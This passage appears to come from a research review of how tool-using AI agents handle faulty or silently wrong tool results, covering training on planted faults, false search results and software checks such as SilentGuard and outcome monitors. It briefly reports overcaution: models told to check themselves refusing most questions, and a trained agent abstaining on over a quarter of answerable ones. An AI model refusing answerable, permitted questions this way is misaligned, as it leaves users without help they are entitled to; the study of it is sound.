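Real services also return faults on fewer than 40% of calls. At a more realistic rate of 5%, the trained agent with the recovery text still did better, completing 62.2% of the held-out tasks, compared with 53.2% for the untrained agent without it. Because the agents differed in both training and recovery text, this comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from training.

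### Training on examples of recovery

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025) instead train the agent to imitate examples. According to *Bench2Robust*, these examples are runs with planted failures and notes on how to recover, and the agent can also retrieve similar cases. The faults include timeouts, server errors and factual errors, so at least some of the training involves wrong content.

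*PALADIN* compares its agent with an untrained model, an agent trained only on successful runs, an agent trained on pairs of errors and corrections, and an agent that follows a method called CRITIC and has access to recovery instructions 70% of the time. These comparisons can show whether examples of recovery help more than examples of success. But they don't separate wrong results that come without an error from other faults, so they can't show whether the agent learned to notice such results.

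Two other projects that *Bench2Robust* discusses add little evidence on silent faults. RobustBench-TC (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents under disturbances other than tool failures. In its test, a tool failure always occurs on the first call, but none of these failures is silent. ToolBench-X (Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of unreliable tools that includes neither partial nor stale results.

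### When faults in training do harm

Faults also make training harder, even when they all produce error messages. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips using six lookup tools. During training, calls failed at random with a message that the tool was unavailable. They tested the agents with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, but at 10% the agent learned more slowly and completed clearly fewer test tasks.

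A 10% failure rate adds up over a long task. The successful runs that the model imitated before reinforcement learning contained 9.2 tool calls on average. At that length, about 62% of runs would have at least one failure at a 10% rate, compared with 38% at a 5% rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures keep the agent from completing tasks during training, which leaves it with too few rewards to learn from. They didn't test the agents with faulty tools, so the experiment measures how much the faults hurt performance but not whether they made the agent more robust.

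*Bench2Robust* trained with a much higher fault rate, but its 4-billion-parameter agent lost almost no performance when its tools worked. One likely reason is that half of the rollouts for each task had no faults. NoisyAgent's experiments support this explanation. The table shows success in the food delivery tasks for Qwen3-8B after different versions of the training.

| Training | Without noise | With noise |
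|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| No noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every rollout | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Noise in some rollouts, fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Noise in some rollouts, rising difficulty | 22.25% | 21.50% |

When every training rollout contained noise, the agent learned almost nothing, gaining only 1 point in tests without noise and 1.5 points in tests with it. Keeping some rollouts free of noise mattered far more than raising the difficulty gradually, which added 1.5 points in tests with noise. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison in only one of their six areas, but the effect of keeping some rollouts free of noise was large.

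Rewarding an agent for recovering from faults can also teach it to repeat itself. *Bench2Robust* uses a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. Without that penalty, the agent's repetition rate passed 80% and training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, even though the reward already penalized identical calls. Repetition often works in an emulator where most faults clear by the next call.

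## Results of training on wrong results alone

An agent trained only on silent faults can't raise its score by coping better with error messages, which removes the main ambiguity of the mixed runs. Yang and colleagues published the most direct test in September 2026. They trained agents on correct and wrong search results, then measured how often the agents adopted a wrong answer and how accurate they were when the results were correct. The gains were small and inconsistent. A November 2026 study found much larger gains on a task where the agent could still find the true source.

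### Five training methods

Some of the training questions come from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and others are about facts that change over time. Yang and colleagues paired the questions with synthetic search results and tried five methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example runs. One version used 194 successful runs by Qwen3-30B with correct search results. A second added the 64 runs in which the same model had resisted a wrong result.

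Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs, of which Yang and colleagues had 327. For a continuation *r* that resists the wrong result and a continuation *a* that adopts it, DPO minimizes

−log σ( *β* [ log(*π*(*r*)/*π*₀(*r*)) − log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)) ] )

Here *π* is the probability under the model in training, *π*₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as resistance becomes more likely and adoption less likely, compared with the original model. Yang and colleagues set *β* to 0.1.

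GRPO training uses an outcome reward and 452 questions, each once with correct results and once with corrupted ones. Each rollout starts after the search results have arrived, and the model writes at most 512 tokens. A quarter of the corrupted versions contain plausible false answers, a quarter answers to unrelated questions, and a quarter invented or absurd values. In the remaining quarter, only one of the five search results is false and the other four give the correct answer.

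The fifth method, on-policy distillation, has a "student" model write an answer after a fixed search result. A "teacher" model then provides a training signal for each token, based on log *p*(teacher) − log *p*(student), which shifts the student toward tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability. The researchers tried this only on Gemma-4-12B.

### Adoption and accuracy after training

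The test used 418 other questions, with plausible false answers edited into real search results. The table gives the adoption rate and clean accuracy of the three models that went through the first four kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen3-30B: adoption | Clean accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B: adoption | Clean accuracy | Gemma-4-31B: adoption | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 92.8% | 68.8% | 94.5% | 67.2% | 95.5% |
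| Fine-tuning, correct results only | 81.9% | 91.6% | 80.9% | 83.5% | 61.2% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning, with resistance added | 78.6% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 85.6% | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| DPO | 78.4% | 91.1% | 67.4% | 93.8% | 66.1% | 95.2% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 92.1% | 71.3% | 94.7% | 68.1% | 95.5% |

Only DPO lowered adoption of wrong results in all three models. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.8), for Qwen3-30B, whose clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. For the other two models, the interval includes zero.

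GRPO lowered adoption only in Qwen3-30B, by 2.5 points, and the interval for that drop also includes zero. The trained and untrained versions of this model ran with different settings for handling context, so the comparison is weaker than the others. All the intervals reflect variation between questions, not between training runs or repeated tests, and Yang and colleagues didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons.

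Fine-tuning did the most damage to the two models that learned from another model's runs. GPT-OSS-20B lost 11 points of clean accuracy and adopted wrong answers more often. Adding the examples of resistance had no consistent effect. Compared with fine-tuning on correct results alone, it lowered adoption of wrong answers by 2 to 3 points in Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B but raised it by about 10 points in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong answers least often after training without those examples, but its clean accuracy fell by 7 points. It may have become worse at using search results, whether right or wrong.

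Yang and colleagues used distillation to train three versions of Gemma-4-12B, with wrong results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the examples. Adoption of wrong results rose slightly in all three, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 71.8%, 73.0% and 58.6%. The wrong answer reached the trained models in far fewer runs, 91 to 180 of the 418, compared with 359 for the untrained model.

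One explanation is that these models often stopped searching and answered from memory. Without a tool, the untrained model answers 45.5% of the questions correctly. If the trained models searched only in the runs where the wrong answer reached them, their clean accuracy would be roughly 65%, 66% and 56%, not far below the measured values. The adoption rate doesn't show this change because it counts only exposed runs. Over all 418 questions, the version trained mostly on wrong results gave the false answer in about 18% of runs, down from 68%, but it also lost much of the benefit of the search tool.

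### Possible reasons for the small gains

The amount of training was small. With eight examples per update, supervised fine-tuning made about 50 to 65 updates and DPO about 80. GRPO made 226 updates from 3,616 short answers. All three methods used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested. They didn't vary the amount of data, so more training might have helped.

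A more basic problem is that the agent had almost nothing to check against, because every search in the test returns results that support the false answer. The GRPO training had the same problem, except in the 113 prompts where four of the five results were correct. Even those could have taught the wrong habit, because a model earns the reward on them by giving the answer that most of the results support.

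The models also don't know many of the facts they are tested on. Without a tool, Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B answer 42%, 38% and 55% of the test questions correctly. A model that doesn't know the answer has no good reason to reject a plausible false one. This explains only part of the result, because in the main evaluation the same models gave up 49% to 75% of their correct answers after a wrong search. Keeping those answers would have lowered adoption of wrong results by roughly 27 to 32 points, several times more than any of the training did.

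The reward for correct answers probably contributed to GRPO's poor results. If the model doesn't know the fact, it gets a reward of 0 whether it adopts the false answer or admits uncertainty. The rollouts also began after the search, so the model got little practice in deciding what to look up next. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because DPO directly favored resisting the false answer and still achieved little.

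### Searching past useless documents

An agent needs a different skill when a search returns nothing useful. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a language model that emulated a search engine, and made its results worse as training went on. To prepare the emulator, they collected real search results and had a model judge whether each document contained enough information to answer the query. They then fine-tuned the emulator to write five short documents that contain enough information when its prompt includes the word "useful", and five that don't when it includes "noisy". The prompt also contains the question and the correct answer.

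At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy documents is

*p*ᵢ = *p*<sub>s</sub> + (4<sup>*i*/*m*</sup> − 1) ÷ 3 × (*p*<sub>e</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>)

where *p*<sub>s</sub> is the starting probability and *p*<sub>e</sub> the final one. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the probability starts at 0 and ends at 0.75. Over 200 steps, it reaches about 10% at step 50, 25% at step 100 and 46% at step 150. The agent therefore learns to use the search tool before most searches fail. The reward depends on how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one.

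In tests with real Google searches, this agent answered an average of 40.9% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 39.5% for an agent trained on real Google results. Sun and colleagues estimate that running the emulator for training cost about $71, while the same number of real searches would have cost $587.

They also compared the rising schedule with a fixed noise probability of 50%. The rising schedule did better, scoring 34.5% against 32.6% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 36.1% against 34.8% with a Llama model. They credit the order, from easy to hard, but the amount of noise differed too. For the Qwen model, the probability rose only to 25%, which works out to an average of about 10% over the run, so the lower noise could explain the gain equally well. The comparison also didn't include an agent trained only on useful documents, so it can't show whether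 the noise helped at all.

The noisy documents rarely test whether an agent can catch a false answer. In one example, the question asks for the sequel to Caleb Carr's novel *The Alienist*, and the noisy documents cover the television series and the plot but never name a sequel. With no candidate answer to adopt, the agent clearly needs to keep searching. It can handle such cases by searching until a document contains an answer, but this rule would make it stop too early if that answer were false.

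The emulator makes factual errors, but the reward doesn't reliably penalize agents for missing them. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, a document labeled useful correctly lists Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas third, when Thomas won the race. An agent that answers "Tom Dumoulin" gets the full reward whether or not it notices the error.

An outside test supports this distinction. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added false claims to a collection of Wikipedia passages and tested seven released search agents on it. The ZeroSearch agent was the most easily misled. When the collection contained eight copies of a false claim, the agent switched to the false answer on 72.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. It retrieved the true source in only 7.3% of runs, the lowest rate of the seven. The test used a different search system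 from the one the agent had trained with, which may partly explain its poor performance.

### Training with the true source still available

Yang, Zeng and Li also trained their own agents against false claims, using questions that require more than one lookup. For example, a question might ask where the director of a certain film was born. The added passages would all name the wrong city, in different words. The passage about the director would still be in the collection, but the agent would have to learn the director's name before searching for it.

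Each agent can make up to four searches, each returning three passages, so eight copies of a false claim can fill the top results of the first two searches. On questions that three agents had answered correctly with the unaltered collection, they retrieved the true source in 53% to 72% of runs with one false copy and 20% to 31% with eight. With eight copies, they gave the false answer in 25% to 34% of runs where they had retrieved the true source and 70% to 85% of runs where they hadn't. Most of the errors seem to come from failing to find the true source, although questions with easily found sources may also be easier in other ways.

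To keep agents from learning to recognize fake passages by their style, the researchers made true and false versions of each claim that differed only in the answer. In other training cases, they edited the source so that the alternative answer became correct, or removed the source so that the agent should abstain.

Training started with demonstrations. A 32-billion-parameter model solved questions with a hint that named the articles to look for. The researchers kept 3,582 runs, after checking, among other things, that the model had read an article's title before searching for it. They then removed the hint and trained the agent to imitate these runs. Next came 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with 144 rollouts per step and the following rewards:

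- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the true source, or for abstaining when the source is missing
- 0.25 for a correct answer without the true source
- 0 for abstaining when the source is available
- −0.1 for a wrong answer

The agent also got a bonus for retrieving the true source and the articles leading to it. The bonus doesn't depend on the final answer, so it encourages searching without changing when the agent should abstain. With these numbers, the agent should answer if it is more than about 9% sure and has found the source, or more than about 29% sure if it hasn't.

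GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would undo this design. Suppose one of six rollouts abstains on an answerable question and the other five are wrong. Dividing gives the abstaining rollout an advantage of +2.24, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 10. In early experiments with a penalty of 0.1, agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. The researchers therefore subtracted the mean without dividing, which gives the abstaining rollout an advantage of about +0.08 at that penalty.

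The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Deference is the share of questions on which the agent switches to the false answer, counting only those it answers correctly without the false copies.

| Training | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 8 copies | True source found, 8 copies | Correct answers, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on unaltered passages | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
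| Reinforcement learning with false claims | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with false claims | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |

This is the clearest evidence so far that training can teach an agent to look for evidence against a believable wrong result. The agent finds the true source more than three times as often as before, and it also answers more questions correctly when the false copies are absent. Extra searches alone don't produce this effect; the agent has to search for the director rather than repeat the question about the birthplace. When the researchers forced another agent, Search-R1, to search at least three times, its deference was still 55.5%.

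Reinforcement learning with false claims made the agent worse when it started without demonstrations, even though the true source was available and the reward favored finding it. Untrained agents probably found the source too rarely for training to reinforce doing so. It also mattered which model produced the demonstrations. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own, with the same hints, deference after both stages was 51.5%. With the larger model's demonstrations, removing the bonus for retrieving sources made almost no difference, though that result comes from a single training run.

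The trained agent still answers only one question in six correctly when there are eight false copies. Some of its lower deference comes from abstaining. It abstains on 37.6% of questions when the source is missing, but also on 27.8% when the source is present and there are no false copies, so it often fails to distinguish the two situations.

The results also depend on which model wrote the false claims. The agent deferred to eight copies of a false claim 19.0% of the time when the claim came from Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the training claims, and 38.8% of the time when it came from Phi-4. Once the agent had found the true source, deference was low for both (5.6% and 13.0%). When it hadn't, the gap was larger (31.9% and 57.0%), and the agent abstained half as often with Phi-4's claims. Its search behavior thus seems to transfer fairly well to unfamiliar text, but its caution partly depends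 on the wording used in training.

### Why the training studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Training | Task | What can expose a wrong result | Reward | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bench2Robust* | Customer service | Usually a repeated call | Completing the task, with partial credit | Tasks completed |
| NoisyAgent, by Chen and colleagues | Customer service, deliveries, travel | Varies with the fault | Meeting the task's criteria | Tasks completed |
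| *ZeroSearch* | Factual questions | Another search, but false answers are rare | Words shared with the correct answer | Correct answers |
| *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, GRPO | Factual questions | Mostly memory | Correct answer | Adoption and clean accuracy |
| *EchoSpec* | Questions needing several lookups | The true source, with the right search | Correct answer, finding the source, justified abstention | Deference and finding the source |

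The gains from mixed faults are consistent with the small effects on adoption. In *Bench2Robust*, an agent that learns to repeat calls will finish more tasks, since most random faults clear. Repeating calls doesn't help in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, because an identical search returns the same altered text. An agent could therefore improve on the first test without improving on the second.

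The measures differ too. An agent that gets better at recovering from timeouts or staying on task will finish more tasks, but its adoption and deference rates won't fall.

The most important difference between the two studies that measure belief in false search results is probably whether counterevidence was available. But in *EchoSpec*, reinforcement learning without demonstrations failed, which suggests that available counterevidence isn't enough if the agent rarely finds it during training.

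These explanations remain tentative because no study has changed one factor at a time. A follow-up to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* could test the main explanation by keeping the paper's questions and false answers but leaving one authoritative correct page for a second search to find. It would also have to let the agent make that search during training. If adoption of the false answers then fell much further while clean accuracy held steady, the missing evidence would account for much of the original result. If it didn't, adding a few demonstrations of the second search would show whether the agents had lacked practice in finding the page.

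## Checks done by surrounding software instead of the model

Every tool call and result passes through the harness, the software that runs an agent, so developers can put checks there instead of training the model to make them. Where correct results must obey a known rule, such checks have sharply reduced wrong answers without any training. But they do this mostly by stopping the agent from answering, and they miss faults that break no rule.

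### Withholding results that break a rule

Dip and colleagues, who measured silent faults in public research APIs, also built a harness called SilentGuard. Its main check applies to searches that count records. Suppose an agent asks a shop's order service how many delivered orders cost over $50. SilentGuard sends two more queries of its own and tests whether

*N*(delivered and over $50) + *N*(delivered and not over $50) = *N*(delivered)

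If 100 orders were delivered and the service ignores the price filter, all three counts are 100, even though two of them should add up to the third. The mismatch reveals the fault even if nobody knows the correct count. SilentGuard repeats this check for every condition in the search.

When a result fails, SilentGuard sends the same call once more and passes on the new result if it is consistent. If the second result fails too, the next step depends on the rule. An exact rule like the one above holds for any service that applies its filters correctly, so SilentGuard removes the value. From then on it accepts only a count from a query that passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that the count can't be determined. Other rules are only patterns in past results and may have exceptions, so SilentGuard lets the agent keep the value and adds a warning.

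Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 questions about 400 synthetic records. The service returned only counts, and each of the six kinds of fault lasted for the whole run. The table shows averages for seven open-weight models.

| What follows a failed check | Wrong answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The model has to run the check itself | 56.2% | 76.6% |
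| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to say the count can't be determined | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did almost nothing, although the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the check, they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. When the harness blocked replies that a language model judged unreliable, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. That fell to 6.1% when the judging model also received the results of the extra queries.

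SilentGuard rarely leads to the right answer, however. In 95.8% of the runs with faults, the agent gave no count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Losing those correct answers is worthwhile if a wrong count does real harm.

Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of runs without a guard and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. When Dip and colleagues told these models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers were wrong. But their accuracy in runs without faults dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most questions. A harness can apply the same rule without making the model overly cautious.

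The results were more useful on nine real APIs, where the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a simple check that rejects any parameter missing from the service's published list. The agent then gets an error message for a fault that would otherwise be silent, so it can correct its request.

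### Advice that names another tool

An outcome monitor checks tool results against rules and lets the agent decide what to do when a result breaks one. The monitor in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) learns its rules from runs without faults. It might learn, for example, that a price is always positive, that the flight number in a reply matches the one in the request, or that a status is always one of a few words. A rule has to hold in every example from those runs, and each kind of rule needs a minimum number of examples. When a later result breaks a rule, the monitor keeps the result and adds a note listing the broken rule and the tools that could do the same step.

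The main test used 80 of ToolMaze's more complex workflows, all with silent faults, and the rules were learned from other workflows. The share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 completed tasks to 20.

The list of tools seems to explain most of this gain. In a control test, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general warning to every result. The warning alone raised completion by only 0.9 points, and adding the list of tools raised it by another 11.4 points. This also helps explain why warnings failed in the SilentGuard tests, since an agent that is told a number is suspect but not what to do next tends to report the number. When Dip and colleagues added the names of recovery tools to their warning, wrong answers fell to 37.2%.

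The monitor helped less when agents could finish despite the fault. In τ-bench's simulated shop, it raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks when an order had an impossible status, but completion stayed at 35 of 50 when an order's total didn't match its item prices. False alarms can also mislead an agent. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, the monitored and unmonitored agents each completed 74 tasks, but each succeeded on five that the other failed.

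### Making the model check its work

Software can also decide when a check takes place and let the model carry it out. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared four policies on 31 mathematics problems in which at most one tool result was wrong. Under mandatory reflection, the harness intercepts the first answer and prompts the model to check its reasoning and tool use before submitting again. Two other policies make the check optional. In one, a fresh copy of the model can review a claimed result without seeing the earlier reasoning. In the other, a tool tests the result by a different method, such as putting a root back into the equation.

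The first two columns show accuracy when a tool result was wrong. False distrust is the share of fault-free runs in which the model rejected a correct tool result.

| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Runs with a check, both models | False distrust, each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% | 81.5% | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Mandatory reflection | 100% | 100% | 90.9% | 3.2% |
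| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 0% |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% | 0% |

The optional policies did worse because the models often didn't check. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the other verifier in 19 of 55, though they sometimes checked in other ways. Under these policies, the models were right in 95% to 100% of runs that included a check of any kind, compared with 35% to 43% of runs without one.

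Mandatory reflection probably looks better here than in ordinary use. The wrong result disappeared after one call, so the 11 of 55 runs that repeated the call automatically received the correct value. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. No policy asked for a second answer without also asking for a check, although a second attempt alone was enough in Tao and Yin's tests. The false distrust figures are also rough. A rate of 3.2% is one problem in 31, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

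*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of organizing checks in coding, using seven frontier models. Instructions at the start and reminders along the way brought only modest gains on average, and the gains varied by model. The researchers consider independent review more promising.

### Checking an action before repeating it

Refunds, unlike lookups, aren't safe to repeat blindly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* therefore puts a wrapper around each action:

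1. The wrapper sends the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the reply leaves the outcome unclear, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits and then runs a verifier, a read-only test for the intended effect.
3. If the effect is there, the wrapper reports success. If it is missing, the wrapper sends the action again with the same key. If the verifier can't tell, the wrapper waits and tests again.

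The verifier has to check everything the action was supposed to change. For an invoice, it should confirm both the number and the amount, since a half-finished action can leave a row with neither.

The study covered 300 runs on two simulated office tasks. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper raised success on this task from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. The baseline was weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. In a separate comparison, the success rate was about 80% for an agent that checked but never retried, 72% for the full method and 58% for blind retrying, so checking seems to matter more than retrying.

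This method mostly handles faults that show up as errors. The wrapper accepts a success message without running the verifier, so it misses false reports of success. A developer could run the same verifier after every reported success, but the study didn't test this.

### Faults that break no written rule

Software checks work well on broken constraints, missing effects and contradictions between calls. They fail when a wrong value satisfies every rule, and training faces the same limit. Dip and colleagues built a service that gave false counts and kept its answers to the extra queries consistent with them. Their full check caught only 2.8% of the false counts.

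Software checks also miss faults that no rule covers. Dip and colleagues added six kinds of fault after finishing SilentGuard and ran the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. Panthi and Abdelfattah asked someone who didn't know their monitor's rules to design faults based on real incidents. The monitor caught about 46% of these faults. It did well on values of the wrong kind but caught none of the 16 shortened results.

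A wrong answer can also pass a rule because the agent sent the wrong query. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from the real APIs. In 14, the agent had left out one of the user's conditions, and in 38 it had written a different query whose counts were consistent with each other. SilentGuard tests only whether the service answered the request it received, so it doesn't check that the request was what the user wanted.

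Some wrong results can be recognized only from the conversation. An order status of "shipped" is valid, but an agent should doubt it if the customer has just said the parcel is on the table. Code would catch this only if a developer had anticipated the remark. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows how much such task knowledge can add. Its general checks, such as recalculating a total from the tool results, caught 60% of failed runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every call the task required raised this to 96%. But the checks were developed by studying failures in those same runs, and someone has to list the required calls for each task. Recalculating a total also can't reveal missing rows, which was a weakness of the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested.

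The same caution applies to the most impressive result on silent faults, from *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026). In its simulation, tools returned plausible wrong results. Without a verifier, 17.6% of the system's answers were wrong and went undetected. With a verifier, no wrong answers went undetected, though the system made about 1.8 times as many calls. But each planted fault violated a success criterion written for that task, and the agent was simulated too. A verifier that can test something close to that criterion could plausibly catch every fault, but developers rarely have such a criterion for a new request. In a small test with a live model, the verifier raised the number of successful runs from 29 to 30 out of 30.

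### Cost and false alarms compared with training

Training is done once, but software checks add time or expense to every run. SilentGuard raised the time per faulted run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and nearly tripled the number of tokens. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor added only 7% to the cost of the model, while a second model that reviewed each call before it ran added 498%. Each extra lookup a trained agent makes also adds time or expense, and agents don't easily learn to check only the results that need it.

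Software checks clearly raise fewer false alarms. The exact count check raised none in fault-free tests. In an audit on ToolMaze, the learned rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and flagged 1.39% of correct results. In signal detection terms, these rates give a *d*′ of about 3.0, compared with 0.84 for the untrained agents in Kraishan's study. ToolMaze's faults are deliberately obvious, but *d*′ would still be about 2.1 with the 46% detection rate for incident-based faults. Training has so far come with more unneeded caution. For example, the best agent in *EchoSpec* declined to answer more than a quarter of answerable questions.

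Whether software can check a result exactly depends on the tool. Dip and colleagues examined the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 61 of 84 operations allowed an exact check. These were mostly searches and lists, and few lookups of a single record qualified. When an agent looks up one customer's order, as in the refund example, the software may therefore be able to test the result only against learned patterns.

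For now, it makes sense to let software enforce every exact rule and to train models only for doubts that depend on the task. The evidence for this division is indirect, because no study has compared the two approaches on the same faults.

### Combining software checks with training

Dip and colleagues directly tested a combination of training and software checks on silent faults, training two small models that could see the harness's warning. After Phi-4-mini learned from examples to refuse a suspect count, its wrong answers fell from 100% to 0% on the fault used in training and from 73.3% to 6.7% on five others. It also answered every fault-free question correctly. But its refusals depended on the warning. When the service's false counts passed the harness's check, the model reported them every time.

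Training the models to repair the count worked less well than training them to refuse. On unfamiliar faults, Phi-4-mini gave a confident wrong answer 45.3% of the time, and 90% of the time when its word choice was partly random.

Software could also score training runs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) rewards an agent according to the decisions of a program that blocks forbidden tool calls, so that the agent learns to comply and the program rarely has to block one. The program enforces written policies, such as limits on sending money. Using a check like SilentGuard's to reward an agent for how it handles wrong results has only been proposed. It would be most useful with real services, because an emulator already logs the faults it plants. But every wrong result that passed the check would count as correct, and training would then reward the agent for trusting it.

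If software exposes a fault during a run and the agent then finds the right value, that run could serve as a demonstration. This too is untested, although the *EchoSpec* training did use rules to select its demonstrations.

It is less clear whether agents keep checking once the software is removed. *Harness-S* (2026) trained agents with extra support from the harness and tested them without it. These agents read a record back after changing it more often than agents given ordinary training. When their usual tests were blocked, they wrote their own checks in 48.5% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the ordinarily trained agents. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) trained models on legal and mathematical problems with a program that structured their reasoning. The models did as well or better once the program was removed, and putting it back could make them worse. Neither project planted wrong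 tool results.

Checking tools and reminders don't always keep agents in the habit of testing, even while they are in place. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, testing among the coding agents fell 57% with these supports and about 45% without them, though the difference may be chance because each setup had only one training run.

*Harness Annealing* (2026) suggests measuring how much an agent depends on its surrounding software by subtracting its score with less support from its score with more. A developer could test an agent trained on planted faults in the same way, with its software checks on and then off. If the agent adopts far more wrong values without the checks, the developer has to keep the checks running after deployment.
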